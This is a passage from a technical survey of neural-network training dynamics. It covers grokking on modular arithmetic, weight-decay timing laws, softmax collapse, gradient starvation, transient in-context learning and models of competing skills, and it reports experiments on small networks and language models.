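| Reaching the threshold | λ < (ay − Λ_g²)/(2Λ_g) | λ ≈ 0.0007 |
| Fitting the training data | λ below a constant | λ ≈ 0.00084 |
| Stable steps | η < 2/(Λ_max + 2λ) | η ≈ 19 for weak decay |

Here Λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the kernel. Near the limit for reaching the threshold, growth slows and the time needed increases without bound, but only logarithmically.

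The grid had the predicted layout. Networks with small ηλ only memorized, those in a middle region grokked, and stronger decay or larger steps led to forgetting or a failure to fit. Among the networks that grokked, the number of updates needed to reach 10 percent test accuracy was proportional to 1/(ηλ).

The second grid contained 42 by 45 small transformers, each trained for 60,000 updates on the same pairs. Transformers don't have the scaling property used in the derivation, but their boundary between memorizing and grokking also followed 1/λ. The time to 80 percent test accuracy was again proportional to 1/(ηλ), with a median of 0.92/(ηλ).

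Pracher and colleagues fitted the curve for the number of updates by adjusting a starting strength, a threshold, the product ay and an overall time factor, so the positions of the limits are not independent predictions. The fitted start and threshold, 0.9282 and 0.9285, differ by only 0.03 percent, and the time factor slows the equation about 25-fold. Because Λ barely grows in this fit, the fit can't show that kernel growth caused the transition. Pracher and colleagues say that these values are not measurements of Λ and that the comparison tests only how the time depends on η and λ.

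The absolute times are also too long for the simple formula. The boundary η ≈ 0.00011/λ with 24,000 updates means that a network needs about 2.6/(ηλ) updates to generalize. By then, a pattern that started near zero would be within 0.01 percent of its final strength. The formula could match this time only if the threshold were that close to the final strength, or if growth were slower than the equation gives.

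The derivation considers a single frequency. It assumes that u stays close to an eigenvector of the kernel, that most of the relevant error lies along u, and that other frequencies have little effect. The training set in both grids makes these assumptions easier to satisfy because it contains every pair with certain values of a − b, so shifting both inputs by the same amount turns one training pair into another. A random training set would mix the frequencies more. Because the equations include only one frequency, the theory cannot predict how many frequencies survive or whether one suppresses another.

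### Weights that the training data cannot see

Kim's model is linear in its weights, f(x) = φ(x)·θ, with a fixed list of features φ(x). When there are more weights than training examples, some combinations of weights have no effect on any training output, though they can affect outputs on unseen inputs. The gradient of the loss doesn't change these combinations, so they keep their random starting values until weight decay removes them.

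A model with two weights is enough to show the delay. Let f = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The only training input is (1, 0), and the test input is (1, 1), both with target 1. Training quickly brings θ₁ close to 1. The training error doesn't depend on θ₂, but θ₂ adds its full value to the test output. If θ₂ starts at 5, weight decay at rate λ shrinks it as 5e^(−λt), so it takes 4.6/λ units of time to reach 0.05. The test error falls because this leftover random weight shrinks, not because a second feature grows and overtakes the first.

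Kim solves the general case for gradient descent with momentum, which adds β times the previous step to each new one. A steady push builds up to 1/(1 − β) times its original size. The number of updates needed to shrink the invisible component by a factor F is therefore

$$k\approx\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}\ln F$$

for weak decay. This assumes that the decay term passes through the momentum along with the gradient. If the optimizer applies decay directly to the weights, the factor 1 − β disappears, and with β = 0.9 the delay is ten times as long.

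Some invisible combinations don't affect the output even for new inputs. One of Kim's simulations had 60 weights, 20-dimensional inputs and 8 training examples. The training data fixed 8 directions, 12 others affected only the outputs for new inputs, and the remaining 40 affected no outputs. Enlarging the component in the 12 directions after the fit left all training outputs unchanged and delayed generalization by the predicted number of updates. Such simulations confirm the algebra, since the model satisfies the theorem's assumptions exactly.

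The test on modular addition used p = 17 and 128 quadratic neurons, with 27 combinations of η, λ and β. For the runs that reached 90 percent test accuracy, Kim plotted the logarithm of the time taken against the logarithm of (1 − β)/(ηλ). The slope was 1.01, compared with 1 for exact proportionality. All the runs used the same training pairs and starting weights, so the result does not show how much the delay varies between seeds.

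Measurements inside one of these networks contradict the assumption of fixed features. The test loss approached its final level at a rate of 0.00045 per update, while the theory predicted 0.00060. Kim describes this as agreement within 25 percent, but the theory also allows a rate twice as high when the regularized solution is already the best one for unseen inputs along the invisible directions. More importantly, Kim identified the invisible directions at update 2,000 and found that the network's component along them shrank several times more slowly than the test loss. Kim takes this as a sign that the network was still learning features.

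Kim says the mechanism does not explain grokking without weight decay, the creation of new features, the sudden jump in accuracy, or how the delay depends on the amount of data. The theory also excludes adaptive optimizers such as AdamW and the noise from training on small batches.

### A proof of grokking without feature learning

In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) prove that a linear model can go through the whole sequence. They study ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features by minimizing squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights. The target can be any function that these features can represent exactly.

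Earlier theoretical papers had proved parts of the sequence, such as a change in the solution that training favors, without proving that the early solution generalizes poorly and the late one well. Xu and colleagues prove all three steps for gradient descent from random starting weights: the training error becomes small early, the test error stays above a chosen level long afterwards, and the test error eventually falls as low as desired. The proof requires enough training examples, many more features than examples, and mild conditions on the features' distribution. Under these conditions, a small enough λ makes the delay as long as one likes.

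In the simplest case Xu and colleagues study, the target is zero for every input, so there is no rule to discover. The model starts with random outputs, learns to output zero on the training examples, and outputs zero on other inputs only after weight decay has removed the remaining weights. They also trained two-layer ReLU networks on this target and found that the delay depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

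*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* earlier showed delayed generalization in linear regression, but only under contrived conditions. The model had two training points and three distracting inputs, and its starting weights strongly favored them. The paper also found delayed generalization in Gaussian process classifiers, which did not need a special starting point. Neither kind of model showed the delay without a penalty on complexity.

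### Why the 1/(ηλ) law cannot identify the mechanism

Once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay acts at a rate proportional to λ, and under squared loss the remaining error is also roughly proportional to λ. If every slow change in the weights depends on these two quantities, measuring time in units of 1/λ removes λ from the equations. The delay is then a constant divided by λ, regardless of which slow change causes it.

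| Model | What changes after the fit | Time required |
|---|---|---|
| Two competing features | An efficient feature replaces a memorizing one | (1/λ) ln(w_m/√w_g) in the worked example |
| Pracher and colleagues | The kernel strengthens along a useful pattern | 0.415/λ to 90 percent strength |
| *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* | Weights that don't affect the training outputs shrink | (1/λ) ln F without momentum |

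Only the two-feature model contains competition. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* gives a general description of the shared pattern, in which the network quickly reaches weights that fit the data, then slowly drifts among such weights toward a smaller norm. The drift may or may not change the features. Pracher and colleagues themselves state that timing of this form does not show whether a network is learning features or using fixed ones.

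The constants could be more informative. In the linear model, making the invisible component ten times larger adds 2.3/λ to the delay. In the slow limit of the kernel equations, starting at 10 percent of the final strength instead of near zero shortens the time to 90 percent strength by less than 1 percent. Rescaling the right component of a real network after the fit might therefore distinguish between the two explanations. Kim tried this only in the linear model and lists deeper networks as a next step.

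### Features that change while the loss is flat

Measuring the features is more direct. If the features were fixed, a new output layer fitted to them with the same training pairs and penalty would have the same test accuracy at every point in training. During a stretch of nearly flat training loss in Kumar and Sankaranarayanan's 20 networks, the test accuracy of such a refit rose to 90 percent, which a model with fixed features cannot explain.

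They extended the experiment to deeper networks, with 40 runs at each depth. To pass, a network had to make at least 75 percent of its rise from 10 to 90 percent test accuracy while its training loss was within about 3 percent of its late peak. It also had to classify its training pairs correctly at every check in that period, show a clear increase in the share of neuron activity that depends on a + b, and finish with at least 99 percent test accuracy. The number of networks that passed was 34 with two hidden layers, 40 with three, 39 with four and 38 with five. These results depended on careful tuning. With the same settings, no network passed when p was 23 instead of 31, or when the layers had 512 neurons instead of 256.

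In one-block transformers trained on 20 percent of the pairs for p = 113, the training loss rose while test accuracy improved. The median increase was 33 percent over ten runs, and every training pair stayed correct at every check. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan multiplied all scores by a factor that they let decay slowly, which made the network less confident and raised the loss. Without that factor, the loss fell by 7 to 10 percent over the same period. Features can therefore improve without a fall in training loss.

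The two also prove that features can improve while the loss stays nearly flat. One theorem applies to any prime p of at least 101, with training on just under half the table from specially constructed weights. The training loss then varies by less than half a percent while test accuracy rises from zero to 100 percent. The network needs at least p(p² + 3)/2 neurons, which is more than 515,000 for p = 101, and the proof does not show that training from random weights ever reaches such a starting point.

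Pracher and colleagues averaged the kernel's entries by answer in a network trained on addition modulo 97. They saw wave patterns sharpen between updates 3,000 and 20,000, after training accuracy had largely leveled off. To test whether the kernel affects the delay, they trained 40 pairs of networks, each pair sharing the same data and starting weights. During the first 3,000 updates, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel toward that of a trained teacher network. These networks reached 50 percent test accuracy at update 13,500 on average, compared with 20,200 for the others.

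That is causal evidence that an early change in the kernel shortens the delay. But the penalty changed many frequencies at once, and the teacher's kernel carries information about how the answers are related, which the student would otherwise have to learn from its training pairs.

None of these measurements shows that one feature's growth limits another's. The share of activity that depends on a + b can rise either because useful features grow or because other activity decays, and the kernel equations contain only one feature. To demonstrate competition, researchers would have to weaken one feature during training and check whether another then grows faster.

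### Leaving the kernel regime

Kumar and colleagues, who explain grokking as a network's move out of the kernel regime, give three conditions for a delay. The top eigenvectors of the starting kernel must be poorly aligned with the correct answers. The dataset must be large enough for the network to generalize eventually, but not so large that training and test loss fall together. The network must also start in the kernel regime, so that it does not learn features immediately.

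This account predicts that changing the starting conditions can remove the delay even if η and λ stay the same, and Kumar and colleagues' experiments with the output scale support this prediction. *Position* (2025) uses simplified linear models and combines several such changes into one ratio, the size of the starting weights relative to the target. Larger targets, smaller inputs, smaller starting weights and a smaller output scale all lower the ratio and shorten the delay.

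However, changing the scale does not fully separate the explanations. Smaller starting weights also leave a smaller invisible component for decay to remove, so Kim's model also predicts a shorter delay, though the delay shrinks only logarithmically. Experiments that hold the features fixed give a cleaner comparison.

### Experiments with fixed features

In *Structured Features Overfit Where Random Features Grok*, Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026) trained only the output weights of a linear model on ready-made Fourier features of the pair (a, b). The task was subtraction modulo 97, with 3,763 training pairs and λ = 0.01. One of the features was already the correct solution, so the model only had to select it.

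With a small set of waves, the model generalized without a delay. As the set grew, its best test accuracy fell:

| Number of independent features | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2,401 | 91% |
| 3,249 | 51% |
| 4,225 | 19% |
| about 1.7 times the number of training pairs | 7% |

The model did not memorize first and generalize later at any size. Test accuracy returned to 100 percent when Kam and colleagues kept the nominal model size but left only 1,089 of the 4,225 waves on. The waves overlap on an incomplete table, which makes the correct one harder to isolate. Kam and colleagues calculated the error that remains at the end of training with this weight decay, which rules out a late recovery with more updates.

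The result is consistent with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, which guarantees a long delay only when λ is small enough. Kam and colleagues tested only one value of λ and expect the delay to return as λ approaches zero. Still, their result shows that fixed features and weight decay don't always produce grokking on modular arithmetic. It also fits the idea that ordinary networks spend the delay forming useful features, though a trained network has a few strong frequencies rather than thousands of equally strong waves.

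*Tracing the Path to Grokking* provides more direct evidence, since freezing the embeddings in a real network suppressed grokking. Together with the refits, this makes it unlikely that the delay arises from fixed features alone in the networks researchers have examined. Leftover weights may still shrink at the same time and account for part of the improvement.

### Grokking without weight decay

As λ approaches zero, the delay grows without bound in all three models in the table above. When λ is zero, the features in the two-feature model keep the proportions they had at the end of the fit. In the kernel equations, the residual error vanishes and growth stops. In the linear model, the invisible weights never shrink. Yet networks can grok without weight decay, so something else must sometimes keep the error from vanishing.

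Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors can explain why many networks fail to grok without weight decay. Once a network classifies all its training pairs correctly, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, without changing any prediction. They found that updates after this point mostly scale up the scores. To compute the loss, the computer adds the exponential of the correct score to much smaller exponentials. With 32-bit numbers, adding less than about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves it unchanged, so when the correct score exceeds the others by about 16, the computed loss is exactly zero, and so is the gradient on the correct score. They call this softmax collapse.

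With the standard loss and no weight decay, networks with two hidden layers of 200 neurons stayed at chance test accuracy when trained on 40 percent of the pairs for p = 113. With more training data, networks began to generalize but stopped when the collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit numbers. Setting the gradient on the correct score to zero by hand stopped generalization in a similar way.

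Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the loss with a function that grows only linearly for positive scores. The networks now grokked without weight decay while their weight norm rose substantially, as it had in Kumar and colleagues' runs without decay. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal relation between weight norm and delayed generalization remains unclear.

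Prieto and colleagues also tested the other half of their explanation, that scaling up the scores causes the delay. With an optimizer that removes the scaling direction from each gradient, models generalized quickly, without the initial period of overfitting. In another experiment, they replaced the one-hot inputs with random binary codes of length 14, which made memorization harder. Training and test accuracy then rose together without regularization.

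The type of loss affects how long the error can keep driving the features. Under squared error with a fixed kernel and no decay, the error along a pattern falls as e^(−Λt), so its total push over all time is finite. Now suppose the loss is cross-entropy and the lead z of the correct score grows at a rate equal to the remaining error, about e^(−z). Then z = ln(1 + t) and the error falls only as 1/(1 + t), so its total push grows without limit. Feature learning would never stop completely in exact arithmetic, but rounding stops it at a finite time.

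Squared-error networks can also grok without weight decay, and the first condition of Kumar and colleagues offers one explanation. If the starting kernel is poorly aligned with the task, the useful patterns have small eigenvalues, and their error lasts for a time of order 1/Λ even after the total loss has become small. The delay would then depend on the kernel and the learning rate, not on λ. Even a delay without weight decay does not prove feature learning, though. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* cites a proof by Levi and colleagues that linear models with random Gaussian inputs can have a large gap between training and test accuracy, and Xu and colleagues note that this analysis does not include weight decay.

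Models that need weight decay may therefore describe only the runs in which decay is the fastest way to generalize. If a network would eventually generalize without it, the delay should level off at very weak decay instead of continuing to grow as 1/(ηλ). The runs in the grid of 7,560 networks were too short to show this. Each ended after 24,000 updates, while the fitted boundary implies a delay of about 5 million updates at the grid's smallest learning rate and weight decay.

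## Competing features outside modular arithmetic

Unlike the frequencies in modular addition, features in other tasks can differ in strength, in how many examples they help with, and in which parts of the network they depend on. Researchers have written equations for each of these differences and compared the equations with networks trained on images, short sequences and text.

### A strong feature that starves a weak one

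*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation. Under cross-entropy loss, an example that the network already classifies confidently adds almost nothing to the gradient. So once the network can classify an example confidently from one feature, it stops learning the example's other features. The paper shows that a feature present in every example of a class slows the learning of one present in only some of them.

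A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that every example contains a strong cue of size 3 and a weak cue of size 1, and that both point to the correct class. A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ has the margin m = 3w₁ + w₂, and gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}=3q,\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}=q,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}},$$

where q is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong class. Starting from zero, w₁ is always three times w₂, so m = 10w₂. At 99 percent confidence, m is 4.6 and w₂ is only 0.46. Without the strong cue, w₂ would have had to reach 4.6. If the strong cue disappears at test time, confidence drops to 61 percent. If it points the wrong way, the correct class gets about 2 percent.

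Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended this to wide networks in the kernel regime, where each feature is a fixed pattern across the training examples. Feature j has a strength s_j, and U_ij measures how much of it example i contains. The variable z_j is the network's response to the feature, meaning how much its outputs use it. With weight decay λ, gradient flow gives

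$$\frac{dz_j}{dt}=s_j^2\sum_i U_{ij}\,q_i-\lambda z_j,\qquad q_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\sum_k U_{ik}z_k\right)}.$$

Each error q_i depends on every feature in example i, so features share error as they do in the two-feature model, but separately for each example. Pezeshki and colleagues analyze a related equation for these errors, whose solution follows a different path to the same equilibrium. They prove that when two features are coupled, strengthening the stronger one lowers the final response to the weaker one.

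The theorem gives the direction of the effect but not its size. In one of their examples, feature 1 has weights 0.8 and 0.6 in two training examples, and feature 2 has weights −0.6 and 0.8. Solving for the resting point with λ = 1 and s₂ = 2 shows that raising s₁ from 2 to 6 increases the response to feature 1 from 1.46 to 3.62. The response to feature 2 falls only from 0.21 to 0.16, a drop too small to call starvation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) also notes that Pezeshki and colleagues don't explicitly show gradients shrinking during training.

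Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes the squared outputs instead of the squared weights. Each example's margin then settles at m_i = q_i/λ, regardless of the features' strengths. But if two cues occur together in the same proportion in every example, as in the calculation above, every gradient still changes their weights in that proportion, so the penalty can't rebalance them.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on ordinary image networks outside the kernel regime. In Colored MNIST, the task is to tell whether a digit is below 5, and a quarter of the labels are wrong. The digit's color agrees with the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training examples but only 10 percent of the test examples. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men make up only 0.85 percent of the training images.

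| Test accuracy | Standard training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, color reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially altered photographs | 30.1% | 67.7% |

The equations led to the penalty, which then worked in networks the derivation doesn't cover. This is a successful but loose prediction. For Colored MNIST, the experimenters tuned the settings on the test environment, and for CelebA they used a variant with four adjustable numbers. They didn't measure whether the responses followed the equations during training.

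The network trained with the penalty had also learned the color. On blank images with only the reversed color, it scored 9.4 percent, the same as the standard network. Its predictions from color were less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color.

Later work supports the idea that a network can contain both a shortcut and the intended feature. *Complexity Matters* (2024) found that the two occupy largely separate subnetworks. The weights in the shortcut's subnetwork shrank as the network learned the intended feature if the shortcut was only weakly correlated with the label, but the shortcut persisted if the correlation was strong. Retraining only the last layer reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut.

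*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that vision models encode the shortcut mostly in earlier layers and forget the intended feature mostly in later ones. A single shared error doesn't distinguish these two processes. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, in a two-layer ReLU network that learns its features, a linear shortcut dominates an exclusive-or rule when the shortcut is as strongly correlated with the label as possible.

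### Two strategies that share a layer

Competing solutions can also help each other. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learns in-context learning early, then loses it. In-context learning means answering from information in the current input, without changing any weights, while in-weights learning uses associations that training has stored in the weights.

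The transformer has two attention layers and sees two labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by an unlabeled one to classify. One of the labeled images always shows the same character as the unlabeled one. Each of the 12,800 characters keeps its label throughout training, so the network can either copy the label of the matching image or use the label it has memorized for that character.

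Singh and colleagues distinguished these strategies by swapping the two labels at test time. A network that uses in-context learning reads the labels from the input and gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the usual label. In-context learning dominated early, coexisted with the memory-based strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then faded.

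The strategy that replaced it was a hybrid, which Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network had memorized which label belonged to each character, but it needed that label to appear somewhere in the input. When the label was missing, accuracy was only 0.08 percent, even after training 16 times as long.

Both strategies use the second layer to find a label and copy it to the output. In the first layer, attention heads link each label to the image before it for in-context learning, but attend to the label itself for the hybrid. Singh and colleagues inserted the final version of the second layer into the network at earlier points in training. This hardly changed the network's behavior at points after the initial learning phase, but freezing the first layer stopped the shift between strategies.

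The shared layer also explains why in-context learning appears at all. When the labels changed randomly between sequences, so that only in-context learning could work, the network made little progress for a long time. It learned quickly once the experimenters gave it a second layer from a network that had learned the hybrid. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid task also helped, but only if they took it after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences.

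Their minimal model has four vectors. The vectors a and d represent the first layer's roles in the in-context and hybrid strategies, and b and c represent the shared parts. Stars mark the values that solve the task, and ⊗ forms all products of the vectors' entries. Gradient descent minimizes

$$L=\left(\|a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\mu\right)\|d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\|^2+\gamma\|a\otimes d\|^2.$$

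Learning either the in-context strategy or the hybrid strategy lowers the loss, but μ leaves an error if the network has only the in-context one. The last term penalizes having both strategies. The gradient on a contains b and c, so any progress the hybrid makes on the shared parts also speeds up in-context learning. In the simulations, μ and γ are both 0.1. The vector d has 160 entries and the others have 20, which makes the hybrid slower to learn.

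The later handover is easier to follow if b and c have already reached their targets. Let x and y be the learned fractions of a and d. Since the model divides each squared norm by its number of entries, the equations reduce, in suitable time units, to

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2\left[(1-x)(1-y)^2-\gamma x y^2\right],\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\tfrac14\left[\left((1-x)^2+\mu\right)(1-y)-\gamma x^2y\right].$$

Since x grows faster, it approaches 1 while y is still small. Under the second equation, y then rises toward μ/(μ + γ) = 0.5. At y = 0.5, x settles at 0.91, which raises the equilibrium value of y to 0.57. In this way, x keeps falling and y keeps rising until x = 0 and y = 1. If μ = 0, y shrinks instead once x reaches 1, so the faster strategy stays.

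Singh and colleagues made in-context learning as good as the hybrid by changing the training data so that the matching labeled image was identical to the unlabeled one, rather than another drawing of the same character. In-context learning then persisted. It also persisted in a 12-layer transformer, although it had not completely disappeared from the comparison run by the end of training.

In the simulation, the hybrid's loss also rose briefly when the in-context strategy was nearly complete. The model's designers had not aimed to reproduce this rise, but they then found a similar one in the transformer's loss curve. They suspect that competition causes the rise but don't fully understand it.

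These predictions are the clearest from any equations in this area, but they are qualitative. The designers chose μ, γ and the vector sizes rather than measuring them, and the equations don't show which change to the data would make μ zero. The model also can't account for some behavior, such as in-context learning fading and then returning when Singh and colleagues added the usual neuron layers to the small transformer and used five images per character.

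Other groups have reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) found it in a different synthetic classification task, and *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found it with the same handwritten characters. In the second paper, in-context learning appeared earlier in a four-layer network than in a 12-layer one, and earlier in networks that reused layers or gained them during training. Neither paper tests the four-vector equations.

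### Skills that compete for each training step

In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rare task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long, and progressed rapidly only after the network had learned the common one. They call this the domino effect and model it at three levels of detail.

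The Geometry model is the most detailed. Each skill corresponds to a fixed direction in weight space, and its level s_i is the distance the weights have moved along that direction. The loss is the sum of (1 − s_i)² over all skills, weighted by each skill's share p_i of the data. If the directions are perpendicular and training uses ordinary gradient descent, the skills don't affect one another.

Skills do interact under sign gradient descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. A more common skill has a larger gradient, so it determines nearly all the signs until the network has learned it. Adam behaves somewhere between ordinary gradient descent and sign gradient descent.

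The Resource model keeps only one number per skill, u_i = 1 − s_i, the part still to be learned:

$$\frac{du_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_iu_i}{\sum_j p_ju_j+N_0}.$$

Here η is an effective learning rate. The fraction is the share of each training step that skill i receives, and N₀ stands for movement that helps no skill. Dividing the equation for one skill by that for another shows that u_i^(1/p_i) is the same for all skills at every moment. If C is this common value, then u_i = C^(p_i), and the time to reach it is

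$$t=\frac1\eta\left[\sum_j\left(1-C^{p_j}\right)-N_0\ln C\right].$$

For two skills and N₀ = 0, the formula gives these times to 90 percent of full skill, in units of 1/η:

| Shares of the data | Common skill | Rare skill | Ratio | Ratio with ordinary gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.90 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.90 | 2.1 | 99 |

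Even a small N₀ weakens this advantage. With N₀ = 0.01, a skill that makes up 1 percent of the data takes 4.2 units instead of 1.9. The domino effect therefore requires the wasted share to be small compared with the rarest skill's share. Liu and colleagues fit N₀ to simulations of the Geometry model. The same value still worked when they changed the number of skills or how the data was divided among them, but it depended on the learning rate, noise and batch size.

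The Domino model is the limiting case, with N₀ = 0 and very unequal shares. The network learns one skill at a time, and each skill takes a time of 1/η to learn.

| Model | What it tracks | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | every weight and the optimizer's steps | how real data divide into skills |
| Resource | the level of each skill | individual weights |
| Domino | the order of the skills | any overlap in time |

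In the shared-error equations, a feature that succeeds removes the error that others depend on. Competition in the Resource model is temporary, since a skill slows others only until it is learned, which frees the optimizer's steps for them. The basic equation can therefore describe delays but not extinction, because every skill is eventually learned.

A second version covers networks with fewer weights than skills, where the directions can't all be perpendicular. It replaces p_i u_i in the numerator with Σ_k C_ik p_k u_k, where C_ik measures the overlap between the directions of skills i and k. A negative overlap means learning one skill undoes another. In simulations with 10 weights and up to 100 skills, some skills never improved and others became worse than they were at the start.

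The best test in an actual network checked the Domino model's prediction that splitting a network into separate parts, one for each skill, removes the need to learn the skills one after another. Liu and colleagues trained a network to square two numbers, x and y, where y was zero 99 percent of the time. In nearly all of 100 runs, squaring y took at least twice as long to learn as squaring x. When they split the network into two unconnected halves, most runs learned both in about the same time.

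Other results are closer to fits than predictions. One network had to learn two parities of two bits each and a third that combined them. It learned the third soon after the first two, but took much longer when the third used unrelated bits, so it was apparently reusing what it had learned. To reproduce the slower curve, Liu and colleagues had to raise the third task's share by hand after step 2,000. In another experiment, with 500 parity tasks, the loss fell at a rate between those predicted by the Domino model and by an older model in which skills develop independently.

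Without weight decay, sign gradient descent reached about 90 percent test accuracy on addition modulo 59, while Adam stayed near zero. The equations can't explain this difference because they don't distinguish training examples from test examples.

In *Neural Succession*, Dipu, Shamil and Chowdhury (2026) fitted Lotka-Volterra equations from ecology, with constant coefficients, to the features of image networks that learned one task after another. They treated features as species, much as Ding and colleagues had treated frequencies. The equations did not beat simpler baselines in any of 60 transitions between tasks, and none of the 330 shorter stretches of training had stable coefficients. A measure of how well the old network already supported the new task predicted forgetting much better, with an absolute correlation of 0.72. Competition between whole tasks may therefore be predictable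 even when fixed interactions between individual features are not.

### Evidence from language models

Liu and colleagues applied an idea from the Resource model to training GPT-2 small, an early language model. Because rare skills should have higher losses, they gave more weight to high-loss examples. Training sped up the most when they did this for only the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Continuing for longer reduced the benefit or even slowed training, which they suspect is because unpredictable text also has a high loss and eventually gets too much weight. The experiment supports the reweighting method, but it didn't measure individual skills or show that they competed.

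A more direct test comes from Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They first analyzed a linear network that compresses its input into N hidden units before performing several tasks. The utility g_i of a feature is its task's share of the data times how much the feature contributes to that task. For a single hidden unit, let v_i be the share of its squared weight on feature i. Their training equation then becomes

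$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=4v_i\Big(g_i-\sum_j g_jv_j\Big).$$

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary biology. A feature grows only if its utility exceeds the weighted average, so the most useful feature replaces all others. With N units, the N most useful features remain.

Suppose a common task makes up 95 percent of the data and has features that contribute 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. A rare task makes up the other 5 percent and has one feature that contributes 1. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.06, all above the rare feature's 0.05. A network with four hidden units therefore never keeps the rare feature, however long it trains, while a network with five does.

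Huang and colleagues then trained language models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, using the open OLMo training code. They inserted two artificial tasks into this text, comparison and modular addition, both on 100 randomly chosen tokens. The frequency of the inserted examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned tasks that appeared less often. Only larger models that saw modular addition often enough showed grokking on it, and larger models also contained more of the Fourier features for the task. The number of these features does not show whether one frequency suppressed another.

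The language models learned the task less well when the experimenters inserted the same total number of comparison examples in larger but less frequent groups, up to 100 examples every 100 batches. The basic Resource model can't explain this, because its skills never decline between examples. Huang and colleagues attribute the effect to ordinary text overwriting what the language models have just learned.

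Their gradient measurements are consistent with this explanation. In the neurons most involved in the comparison task, they compared the update from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the cosine similarity was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, which they interpret as random interference. In the billion-parameter model, it was close to zero, with a spread of 0.02. But the experiment doesn't establish that interference caused the smaller models to fail, because larger models differ in other ways too and the experiment did not reduce interference while keeping size fixed.

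*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) gives a similar account of capacity. A language model trained on web text and a smaller, fact-rich dataset benefits from learning the facts only when the model's size or the fact-rich dataset's share of the training data exceeds a threshold. The paper's theory predicts these thresholds by comparing the best possible allocations of capacity, but it doesn't describe how features grow or disappear during training.

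*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) applies gradient starvation to language more directly. It argues that grammatical patterns dominate the gradient because the loss curves more steeply along their directions, and so mask patterns of meaning. But in the quadratic approximation behind this argument, ordinary gradient descent reduces the error along each direction independently. The network would learn meaning slowly because the loss is flat along the directions for meaning, and removing the grammatical error would not speed this up. An optimizer that limits the total size of each step could make the two compete, as sign gradient descent does in the Geometry model.

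The order in which language models learn tasks can't settle the question either. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that, across training checkpoints, language models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. The Resource model can produce this order when one skill depends on another, but so can a model without competition. None of these language-model studies fitted competition equations to the growth of natural features, or weakened one feature during training to see whether another grew faster. The strongest evidence comes from artificial tasks inserted into text, in models of up to 4 billion parameters.
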